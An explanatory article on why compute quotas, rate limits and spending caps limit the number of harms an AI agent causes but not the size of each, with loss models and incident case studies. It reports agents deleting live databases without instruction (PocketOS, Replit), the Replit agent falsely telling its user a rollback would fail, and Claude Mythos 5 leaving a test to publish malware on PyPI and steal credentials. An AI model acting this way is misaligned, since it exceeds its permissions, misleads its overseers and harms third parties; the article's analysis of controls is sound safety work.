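# Why compute quotas and spending caps limit the scale of AI harm but not its severity

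## What do compute quotas, rate limits and spending caps control?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. It often takes many steps without a person approving each one. Agents cost money to run, sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and run on machines shared by many customers, so the companies that supply and use them set *caps* on what an agent may consume or how often it may act. A *compute quota* caps computation, measured in processor time, operations or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A *rate limit* caps the number of requests or actions in a given period, and a *spending cap* limits the cost of running the system.

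Caps on AI agents limit the scale of harm but do little to limit its severity, so a system with a small budget can still do serious harm. *Scale* is the number of harmful events, or the number of people or systems acted on one by one. *Severity* is the loss that one harmful event causes. Suppose a firm gives each of its delivery drivers forty litres of fuel a week. The allowance limits how far a driver travels, and so how many collisions the driver is likely to have, but not how bad each collision is. A van with one litre in the tank can still hit a cyclist at full speed, and a firm worried about that would fit a speed limiter.

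### The agent loop

An agent is built around a language model, which produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model writes a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software then carries out the request, such as a database query or a file write, and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model gives an answer that contains no request.

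Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example of this cycle in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. In the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and the tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth turn is a sentence telling the user that the tests pass.

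Agents use so many tokens because the software sends the model the whole conversation so far at every turn. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured eight models on 500 real programming problems and found that agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mostly because they reread the same material.

The table prices the four turns at Claude Opus 5.5's rates of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, without the discount for text that the provider has recently processed and stored. The token counts are modest assumptions. The count for the first turn includes the 1,585 tokens that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists as the overhead of a command tool and a text editor.

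| Turn | What the model requests | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 2,000 | 100 | $0.010 |
| 2 | Read two files | 3,000 | 100 | $0.014 |
| 3 | Edit the file, run the tests again | 8,000 | 500 | $0.042 |
| 4 | Nothing; reports the result | 9,000 | 100 | $0.038 |
| Total | | 22,000 | 800 | $0.104 |

Writing the command in the first turn cost a fifth of a cent. A command that deletes a folder or drops a database table would have been no longer and cost no more. The charge depends on how much the model reads and writes, not on what the command does on another machine. A spending cap would have to be below one cent to block that command, but the job itself costs ten cents, so the cap would stop the job too.

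In larger jobs, the command is an even smaller share of the tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) summarises a study in which test runs on long software projects averaged 27.2 million tokens; a hundred-token command is one part in 272,000 of that. Output makes up a larger share of the cost than of the tokens, because output tokens are priced higher than input tokens. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), output at low reasoning effort was 3.6% of tokens but 53.6% of the cost, at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that input accounted for most of the cost. The split depends heavily on the price list, but in both cases the commands are only part of the output, which also includes the model's reasoning and explanations.

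Operators also can't easily match the budget to the task. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used thirty times as many tokens as another. The models also underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it. Operators therefore have to leave slack in the cap for the agent to finish its work, and the agent can use that slack to run more commands.

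### Where the caps sit

The model provider is the first party that can enforce a cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard customer tiers, and requests fail once an organisation reaches its cap. The $500 cap would pay for 50,000 repetitions of the first turn in the table. Anthropic also applies rate limits, and the lowest standard limit for Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests and 400,000 written tokens a minute, enough for 4,000 short commands.

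Some controls with "limit" in their name don't stop usage. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. The hard limit takes a little time to take effect, so recorded spending can slightly exceed it.

A company may also reach a model through its cloud account. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, describes budget controls in Amazon's Bedrock service that cut off access when a session crosses its threshold. For the Claude Platform on AWS, however, Anthropic sets the rate limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

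The software that runs the agent's loop can also limit turns or dollars. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a setting for each, but neither is set by default. Anthropic notes that a maximum of two turns would have stopped the job above before the edit. The command in turn one would still have run, whatever it was. Counting can also fail when an agent delegates to others. In a test by Khan, several agents spending from one budget at the same time exceeded it in all 30 trials when the program did not coordinate their spending, and in none when it did.

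Finally, some agents pay for their model calls from a prepaid wallet, and the payment provider refuses further calls when the wallet is empty.

### Money spent on the agent and money spent by it

A payment account can have a different kind of limit from a spending cap, and confusing the two makes the claim that spending caps don't limit the severity of harm look false. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund.

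If the ticket cost $1,500 and the agent's session cost fifty cents, a five-dollar spending cap would not have stopped the purchase, because the fare never appears on the model provider's bill. A card with a $100 ceiling would have blocked it. That ceiling is a *payment limit*, which restricts the money an agent may move for its user. A payment limit reduces severity because it limits how much of that money the user can lose. If one wallet covers both model calls and shopping, its balance acts as both a spending cap and a payment limit, but it bounds the size of a purchase only in its second role. A payment limit also bounds only losses that pass through the account. An agent with a $100 card and access to the company's files can still destroy files worth far more.

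Shavit and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each of the two problems. They suggest periodic time-outs, which are a form of cap, for agents that run too long without supervision, and a person's approval before a large and irreversible transaction.

The caps discussed here apply only to running a finished model. Some AI rules instead attach duties to a model based on how much compute went into *training* it, as a rough proxy for what the model can do.

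### What caps are for

Anthropic says its caps are meant to prevent unintentional overspending and distribute resources fairly, and it also mentions misuse. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, keep access fair and manage the load on its infrastructure. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests, a harm caused by volume, which rate limits are well suited to control.

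Runaway bills are the best-documented case. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from the public issue trackers of 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. The most common mechanism in the wider catalogue was the retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step at a few cents a time until someone notices. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue shows that overruns recur but can't be used to estimate how often. A spending cap does limit the severity of this kind of harm, as a payment limit does, because the loss is the bill itself.

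How much a well-built cap can promise is clearest from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*. They wanted the person who pays for a run to be able to read the most it could consume before it starts. In their system an agent works in attempts, and a separate check judges the result of each one. A configuration file declares the permitted number of attempts, a ceiling on elapsed time and, if the operator wants one, a token budget. Where a job has several linked steps, and a failure at one step can send work back to an earlier one, the number of attempts can never exceed

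$$(1+R)\sum_v m_v$$

Here $m_v$ is the number of attempts allowed at step $v$, and $R$ is the number of times the whole job may send work back. A job with three steps, four attempts allowed at each, that may send work back twice can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts.

The guarantee on time works in a similar way. Let $W$ be the declared ceiling, $r$ the time reserved for the agent to write a handover note, and $G$ the time allowed for the check. No attempt starts or continues after $W - r$, the agent's total working time stays within $W$, and the full run ends by $W + G$. With a ceiling of ten minutes and a one-minute reserve, attempts stop at nine minutes. The check in the released software may take as long as $W$, so the full run could last twenty minutes.

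Both bounds are proved and useful, and they are measured in attempts and seconds. Neither includes a term for what an attempt does to the files, accounts or people it reaches. An agent limited to nine minutes of work can delete a directory in the first minute.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also report that, for a time, their own software did not fully enforce its time limits. All 69 of their ready-made configurations declared a limit, but the software checked it only between attempts, so the limit did not restrict the length of a single attempt, let alone its consequences. One run with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. They have since changed the software to enforce the limit during attempts.

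### The claim

If an agent has the permissions to do something harmful, and its cap is high enough for its ordinary work, the cap limits how many times the agent can do the harmful thing. It does not reduce the loss from doing it once, unless the harm is *resource-intensive*, meaning that nobody could cause it without a large amount of whatever the cap restricts. The relevant measure is *harm per unit of resource*, the most damage that one token, dollar or action of the budget can cause. For the command in turn one, that figure depends on which files the agent can reach and whether anyone has a backup, not on the price list.

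Caps are still useful, because ten thousand small harms can add up to more than one large one, and a cap directly limits how many occur. Caps may also make severe harm less likely, since an agent that takes fewer actions may have fewer chances to take its worst one. That is the best argument for caps as a safety measure, but it concerns the probability of severe harm, not the size of the loss if it happens. The difference would matter legally under a *bounded-operation requirement*, a duty on developers to state limits on what an AI system can do and to show that they hold. A token budget is easy to state and fairly easy to prove, but a developer could fully comply with it while running an agent that can wipe a customer's records with one short command.

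## Why does limiting the number of actions leave the worst one unchanged?

Insurers keep the number of losses apart from the size of each one, and their standard model makes clear which of the two a cap changes. Let $N$ be the number of losses in a year and $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N$ their sizes. The total loss is

$$S = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_N$$

In Loss Data Analytics' *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials*, a set of exercises for trainee actuaries, the model rests on two assumptions. The sizes are independent draws from one distribution, that of a single loss $X$, and the number of losses has no influence on their size. It follows that

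$$E[S] = E[N]\,E[X]$$

where $E$ stands for the average, or expected, value.

If an agent takes $n$ actions in a year and each has a probability $p$ of causing a loss, the expected number of losses is $E[N] = np$. A cap lowers $n$. Halving the permitted actions halves both the expected number of losses and the expected total loss. The distribution of $X$, the size of a single loss, depends on which files, accounts and people the agent can reach, so the cap doesn't change it or its largest value. This assumption could fail in practice, because an agent with few actions left might choose more drastic ones, or more careful ones.

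Insurance policies also contain limits, but these work differently from a cap. *Non-Life Perils and Coverages* (International Actuarial Association, 2023) gives the example of a car accident that injures four people. The policy pays at most $100,000 for each person's injuries and $300,000 for the accident. One person claims $150,000 and the other three claim $75,000 each. The per-person limit reduces the largest claim to $100,000, bringing the total to $325,000, and the per-accident limit reduces that total to $300,000. A policy may also have an aggregate limit, which is the most it will pay for all covered losses in a period, usually a year (IRMI glossary, *aggregate*).

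All of these limits are in dollars of loss, so each caps what one accident can cost the insurer. This includes the annual limit, since no single payment can exceed the total for the year. A cap on an agent's actions is more like a policy that pays at most three claims a year, each of any size. The insurer would know how many claims it might have to pay, but not how much it could lose. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the per-accident limit is a *per-action limit*, a restriction such as a maximum payment that software checks before each action takes effect. The comparison is imperfect because an insurance limit protects only the insurer. The four people in the accident claimed $375,000, and someone else bears the $75,000 that the insurer doesn't pay.

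### A worked example

Suppose each action an agent takes has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, and otherwise causes no loss. A cap of 1,000 actions a day allows the agent 365,000 a year. If it uses them all, the chance that none causes a loss is 0.99999 to the power of 365,000, or about 2.6%, so the chance of at least one loss is about 97%. The table gives the same calculation for two tighter caps.

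| | 1,000 actions a day | 100 actions a day | 3 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of losses a year | 3.65 | 0.365 | 0.011 |
| Chance of at least one loss in a year | 97% | 31% | 1.1% |
| Expected total loss a year | $36.5 million | $3.65 million | $0.11 million |
| Standard deviation of the total | $19.1 million | $6.0 million | $1.05 million |
| Size of each loss | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

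Cutting the limit from 1,000 actions a day to 100 saves almost $33 million a year on average, but each loss that still occurs is just as big. To get the yearly chance of such a loss down to about 1%, the operator would have to limit actions to three a day, and even the small test-fixing job described earlier needed five.

The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much the total varies around its average, falls more slowly than the average. When losses arrive independently and at a steady rate, the variance of $S$ is $E[N]\,E[X^2]$, and the standard deviation is its square root. Dividing the number of actions by ten therefore divides the average by ten but the standard deviation by only about 3.2. With three actions a day, the standard deviation is almost ten times the average, because most years have no loss and roughly one in ninety has the full loss.

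A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety. An operator with a cap of 100 actions a day has about a one-in-three chance of going three years without a loss. Those years would give no information about how large a loss could be, so they wouldn't show that the agent can't do much damage.

### One large loss or many small ones

Every loss in the example was the same size. Real losses vary, and a cap helps much more with some patterns of variation than with others.

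Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, contrast height with wealth. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and most men are within ten inches of that, but fortunes differ by orders of magnitude. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the difference with a class of 50 students whose heights total about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers total 1,025,000. Many of the students are probably around six feet tall, while almost all the followers probably belong to one celebrity in the class.

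Mathematicians call the celebrity pattern the *principle of a single big jump*. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, give the formal statement. For $n$ independent losses from a suitable heavy-tailed distribution, and for a large amount $x$,

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_n > x) \approx P(\max(X_1, \dots, X_n) > x) \approx n\,P(X > x)$$

The expression on the left is the probability that the total exceeds $x$, and the one in the middle is the probability that the largest single loss does. The two are almost equal, so a huge total nearly always comes from one huge loss. The last step is ordinary probability. If each loss has a small chance $q$ of exceeding $x$, the chance that at least one does is $1 - (1-q)^n$, which is close to $nq$ when $nq$ is small. The approximation improves as $x$ grows. Distributions that satisfy it are called subexponential, and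 according to Foss and colleagues they include all the heavy-tailed distributions commonly used in applications.

A cap that divides $n$ by ten therefore divides the probability of a disastrous total by about ten. Light-tailed losses respond far more strongly. Consider two agents that each lose an average of $300 per action:

- The first agent's losses are heavy-tailed. They follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100, under which one action in a million loses more than $1 million. Over 100 actions, the chance of losing more than $1 million in total is about 1 in 10,000. A cap of ten actions lowers it to about 1 in 100,000.
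- The second agent's losses follow an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed. Over 100 actions, the chance of losing more than $40,000 in total is about 1 in 1,000. With a cap of ten actions it is practically zero, because the ten would have to average more than thirteen times the normal loss.

A cap on actions almost eliminates accumulated ordinary losses but only lowers the chance of a single large one. Stopping the agent once its losses reach some total doesn't solve the problem either. If the rule is to stop at $10,000 in losses, the running total may look normal until one action loses $1 million, and the rule then stops the agent too late.

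Caps do reduce the largest loss an operator is *likely* to see, because an extreme loss is less likely to occur in fewer actions. For the first agent, the median worst loss is about $2,760 in a run of 100 actions and about $610 in a run of ten. But each action's loss still comes from the same distribution, so the agent can take the million-dollar action on any turn, including the first.

Nobody yet has the data to say how heavy the tail of losses is for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, uses assumed severities because systematic claim histories don't exist. Losses from cyber incidents are the closest substitute, and they are very uneven. In the database behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The mean is about 160 times the median, and more than nine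 in ten events cost less than the mean.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) goes further and finds that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly fit distributions with an infinite mean. Taken literally, this would make the insurer's formula useless for judging a cap, since $E[N]\,E[X]$ would be infinite however small $E[N]$ became. Real losses are finite, so the result is better read as a warning that the average of past losses predicts future ones poorly. The fit itself also calls for caution, because Nair and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers announce heavy tails in a new field based on flawed statistics, and better analysis later confirms some of the findings and refutes others.

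For AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It predicts that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and operators make little effort to control the extreme cases. If the trend holds, the number of actions will become a steadily worse measure of how much is at risk.

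### The condition under which a cap bounds harm

A cap can guarantee a limit on total harm if the operator knows one more number. Let $B$ be the budget, in tokens, dollars or actions. Action $i$ uses an amount $b_i$ of it and causes harm $H_i$. The cap guarantees that the amounts used add up to no more than $B$. Suppose that there is also a known ceiling $c$ on harm per unit of resource, so that $H_i \le c\,b_i$ for every action the agent can take. Adding up over all the actions gives

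$$\sum_i H_i \;\le\; c \sum_i b_i \;\le\; cB$$

If each unit of budget can cause at most $c$ harm, total harm is at most $c$ times the budget. Without that ceiling, the cap doesn't limit total harm, because for any figure the operator names, a single action within the budget might cause more. The cap still prevents any harm that would take more than the whole budget to cause.

If a customer-service agent can only issue $5 vouchers, one per action, then each action can give away at most $5, and a cap of 200 actions a day limits the total to $1,000 a day. A spending cap limits a runaway bill in the same way, since each dollar of budget can add only a dollar to the bill.

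The coding agent's first turn cost one cent. If the command in that turn could destroy records worth $10 million, the potential harm is $1 billion per dollar spent, and a $5 spending cap guarantees only that the damage won't exceed $5 billion, a limit too high to be useful. To lower that limit to $10,000, the operator would have to set the cap at a thousandth of a cent, far below the price of a single turn.

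Suppose instead that the operator keeps a backup that the agent can't touch, and restoring it costs $2,000. The most damage one turn can do falls from $10 million to $2,000. The $5 cap allows 500 turns, so total damage can't exceed $1 million, and most of that improvement comes from the backup. Halving the cap would now meaningfully lower that limit, to $500,000.

The derivation also assumes that harms add up, which they don't always do. An agent might copy a password into a file and later publish the file. Either action would be harmless without the other, but together they leak the password. The inequality still holds if $H_i$ means the extra harm from action $i$ given everything that came before, including losses that continue after the agent has stopped. But then $c$ has to bound the harm from the worst action in the worst situation the agent could bring about, which is much harder to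 establish than the length of a command or the price of a token.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Some harms happen because an agent persists. It fails at a task, tries again, and eventually tries something its operator never permitted. A limit on attempts seems well suited to this problem, and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) works out how much such a limit can achieve.

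In the model, an attempt can end the run in three ways. The agent completes the task within its permissions, it stops safely by giving up or asking a person, or it *escapes*, which means that one of its actions has an effect outside what the operator sanctioned. If none of these happens, the agent tries again, up to a budget of $K$ attempts. Let $e$ be the probability of an escape on any one attempt, given that the run is still going, and $h$ the probability that the run ends on that attempt in any of the three ways. An escape on attempt $t$ requires the run to survive the previous $t-1$ attempts, which has probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$, and then to end in an escape. Adding up over all the attempts gives the probability of an escape within the budget:

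$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e\,(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right]$$

This rises with $K$ and levels off at $e/h$, the share of endings that are escapes. An operator who will accept an escape probability of at most $\varepsilon$ can solve for the largest safe budget:

$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1 - \varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $e/h$, no finite budget exceeds the tolerance, so the operator doesn't need the cap for this purpose.

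If $e = 0.01$, $h = 0.05$ and the tolerance is 10%, the formula gives $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$, so the largest safe budget is 13 attempts. The escape probability is 9.7% at 13 attempts and 10.2% at 14. Without a cap it would be 20%, so the cap roughly halves the risk.

The cap also roughly halves the useful work. The probability of completing the task within $K$ attempts has the same form as $F(K)$, with the chance of completion in place of $e$, so the bracket is identical. At 13 attempts, about 51% of runs are still going when the budget runs out. As long as the probabilities stay constant, the cap reduces completions and escapes by the same proportion.

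Other changes do improve it. Bouke splits $e$ into the probability that the agent attempts something out of bounds and the probability that its surroundings let the attempt take effect. In Bouke's audit, the surroundings did so in 20 of the 22 incidents. If tighter permissions halved the second probability, $e$ would fall to 0.005 and $h$ to 0.045, and the same 10% tolerance would allow 50 attempts instead of 13. If the agent instead became more willing to stop, adding 0.05 to its chance of stopping safely on each attempt, $e/h$ would fall to 10% and the agent could keep trying indefinitely without exceeding the tolerance.

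The formula also requires more knowledge than operators usually have. Bouke compares two agents that are each as likely to escape as to complete the task. A run can end only in one of these two ways. For the first agent, each outcome has a probability of 0.01 per attempt, and the chance of an escape within ten attempts is 9.2%. For the second, each outcome has a probability of 0.10, and the chance is 44.6%. An operator who knew only that escapes and completions were equally common couldn't choose a cap. None of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke examined recorded everything needed to estimate the full model, so the values in the worked case are illustrative, not measurements of any real agent.

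The largest safe budget also depends on the probabilities staying the same as the budget changes. An agent that knows it has two attempts left might gamble, or it might give up sooner. Either would change $e$ and $h$, so a cap calculated from runs with a budget of 100 could be wrong for runs with a budget of 13. Bouke describes the result as a bound within the model, not a guarantee, and proposes experiments that compare agents who know their budget with agents who don't. The claim that caps make severe harm less likely depends heavily on how agents respond.

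Even with perfect estimates, $F(K)$ is only the probability of an escape. Uploading a file to an unapproved website and breaking into another company's servers both count as escapes. A 10% tolerance might be reasonable for the upload but reckless for the break-in, yet the formula gives a limit of 13 attempts in both cases. The size of the loss affects the limit only if the operator considers it when choosing $\varepsilon$.

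### When counting actions is enough

In some settings, the number of actions is the right thing to limit, and Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* offers a way to identify them. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano introduced the idea to separate finding a good training objective from preventing catastrophes, and didn't claim that the real world is low-stakes.

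In the formal version, $\rho$ is the most that one decision can change the value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well from then on, and $k$ is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. Their product $\rho k$ is the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. The aim is to keep the total shortfall over $T$ decisions, compared with a system that behaves well throughout, within a constant multiple of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. A hundred times as many decisions then raise the permitted total only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time.

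Here $\rho$ corresponds to the ceiling $c$, with one decision as the unit of resource, and a rate limit restricts $k$. If people take a day to notice a mistake and correct the system, $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes in a day. If an agent sorts customer emails and its worst possible mistake wastes ten dollars of a clerk's time, then handling 1,000 emails a day puts up to 10,000 dollars at risk before a correction, and handling 100 a day puts up to 1,000 dollars at risk. The rate limit is a sound safety measure for this agent, and its operator can set the limit by ordinary budgeting. But if the operator also lets the agent delete the customer database, which would cost ten million dollars, that full amount is at risk even with a limit of one decision a day.

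A low $\rho$ is still not sufficient. Christiano's definition also requires that all the AI systems in the world together can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control from people, which no limit on a single agent can ensure. Small decisions can also add up. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people couldn't understand what the pieces were doing. If nobody recognises a bad decision, nobody can correct it, and $k$ has no limit. Cutting the agent from 1,000 decisions a day to 100 would then slow the decline tenfold without giving anyone a reason to stop it.

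## How has a single command or code change caused serious harm?

When an agent sends a command to a database or cloud service, the receiving software checks a credential, often an *API token* (a secret string that identifies an account). If the account has permission, the software carries out the command, regardless of why the agent sent it or how much compute the agent used to write it.

In a database with a table of customers, `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 7;` reads one customer's row, while the shorter command `DROP TABLE customers;` deletes the whole table. Deleting data can also be far cheaper than reading it, because the model has to process all the rows a query returns but only a line of confirmation after a deletion. At 20 tokens a row and the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, reading a million rows would cost at least $80, and deleting them would cost about a cent.

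### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Cursor, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume and the live data on it in nine seconds.

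Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He says Railway offered no narrower kind. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave access to far more than the job required. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

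At first the loss looked permanent. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while renters arrived at counters where staff had no record of them. Railway then recovered the data, all of it according to Abdelwahab. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduced. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate off-site disaster backups. Crane's original post had more than 6.8 million views by 30 April (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The post predates the recovery, so retellings that rely on it alone overstate the loss.

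A cap loose enough for ordinary work would not reliably have prevented the deletion. The request was about as short as the test command in the earlier coding job, so it cost about as much. A tight limit on turns might have ended the session before the agent found the token, but Crane would have had no reason to set the limit that low in advance.

Crane complains that Railway had neither a rate limit nor a cooldown on destructive requests. A limit of one deletion a day would have allowed this deletion, because it was the first, but a delay before it took effect would have left time to cancel it, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

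At PocketOS, the agent's first mistake was enough to wipe the volume. A cap might have helped more if the agent had kept going. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to continue after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it, and a cap limits how long that can go on.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. It already had permission to change the database, whereas the PocketOS agent had to search for its credential.

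The user was Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had worked with the agent for nine days, asking it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press account quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told it to freeze the code and, according to SaaStr, warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. After some of its database queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

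Replit's system at the time used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent's ordinary permissions therefore covered both. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture gave users no way to enforce one.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. The documentation quoted by The Stack lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. The data was recovered, but accounts differ on who did it. Fortune says Lemkin recovered it manually, whereas *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live data, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything.

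Lemkin was spending enough that a spending cap could have mattered. CPO Magazine reports that he ran up $607 in about a week on top of his subscription, $200 of it in one day, and expected to spend about $8,000 a month at that rate. A $300 cap could have prevented the deletion, but only by ending the project early. Lemkin would probably have raised the cap, since he was prepared to consider spending $8,000 a month.

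During the freeze, the agent should have made no changes, but Lemkin wanted to keep asking it questions. A cap on tokens or turns doesn't distinguish questions from deletions. He needed a permission that restricted what the agent could change.

We can't tell from two famous cases how often agents delete live data without being told to. The accounts of both cases also come mainly from an angry customer and a vendor with a reputation to protect. But the two sides agree on the main facts. In each case, the agent had access to live data and deleted it without being told to, and the data survived elsewhere.

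### Code that other people run

A command acts on systems the agent can reach, but a code change can also do damage on machines the agent has never contacted, because other people copy and run the code.

Programmers share code as *packages* on public registries such as PyPI, the source of most Python software. Many systems download packages automatically, and a package can contain instructions that run as soon as a computer installs it. The publisher pays only for the upload, because the code runs on the computers of those who install it. An agent therefore spends the same amount whether ten machines install its package or ten million. If the code is harmful, the harm counts as severity because the agent acted once, not on each machine in turn.

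Changes to a company's own product spread in the same way. In the coding job described earlier, the agent edited auth.ts, a common name for the file that handles logins, in a turn that cost about four cents. If the edit had accidentally let any password open any account, and the tests hadn't covered that case, the next release would have carried the fault to every customer.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

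Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI during a test of its hacking skills in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described the incident in July. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise.

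In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that numbers the model's 1,881 actions:

- At about action 30, the model reached the real internet using credentials it had found inside the exercise.
- By action 69, it had settled on a plan. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model would publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it.
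- From action 85 to action 560, it mostly tried to get the email address it needed for a PyPI account. The email providers it tried wanted a phone number, and a phone number cost money. The model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, without success.
- It eventually found a free email service that PyPI didn't block, registered an account and, at about action 1,400, published the package.
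- Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the hidden code sent that company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up.
- Between actions 1,456 and 1,560, the model collected the credentials and used them to enter the security company's live database.
- From action 1,685 it worked on another malicious package, until the session timed out.

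PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them for malware. The outcome was milder than it could have been because few others had any reason to install an unknown package.

A single upload of malware can reach many more machines if the package is popular. In one such attack, on the package telnyx, someone reported the malware after 1 hour 45 minutes, and PyPI quarantined it 1 hour 57 minutes later (PyPI, 2026). PyPI warns that systems set to install the latest version automatically leave very little time to react.

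At action 82, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this belief as the explanation and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, but in September it said it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might be real but was about as likely to go ahead. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

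### The same spread without AI

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update called for 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, many of which someone had to repair by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

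CrowdStrike's faulty update and the Mythos 5 package were available for similar lengths of time, but the update reached 8.5 million machines and the package reached 15. This was mainly because CrowdStrike's customers had already trusted it with deep access to their computers and set them to accept its updates, while almost nobody had a reason to install the model's package. Sending the update to a small share of customers first would have greatly reduced the harm, whereas a limit of one update a day would have had no effect.

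An AI agent with permission to release an update like CrowdStrike's could affect as many computers as the employee it replaced. The CrowdStrike outage is evidence of how widely one faulty update can spread, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to release one.

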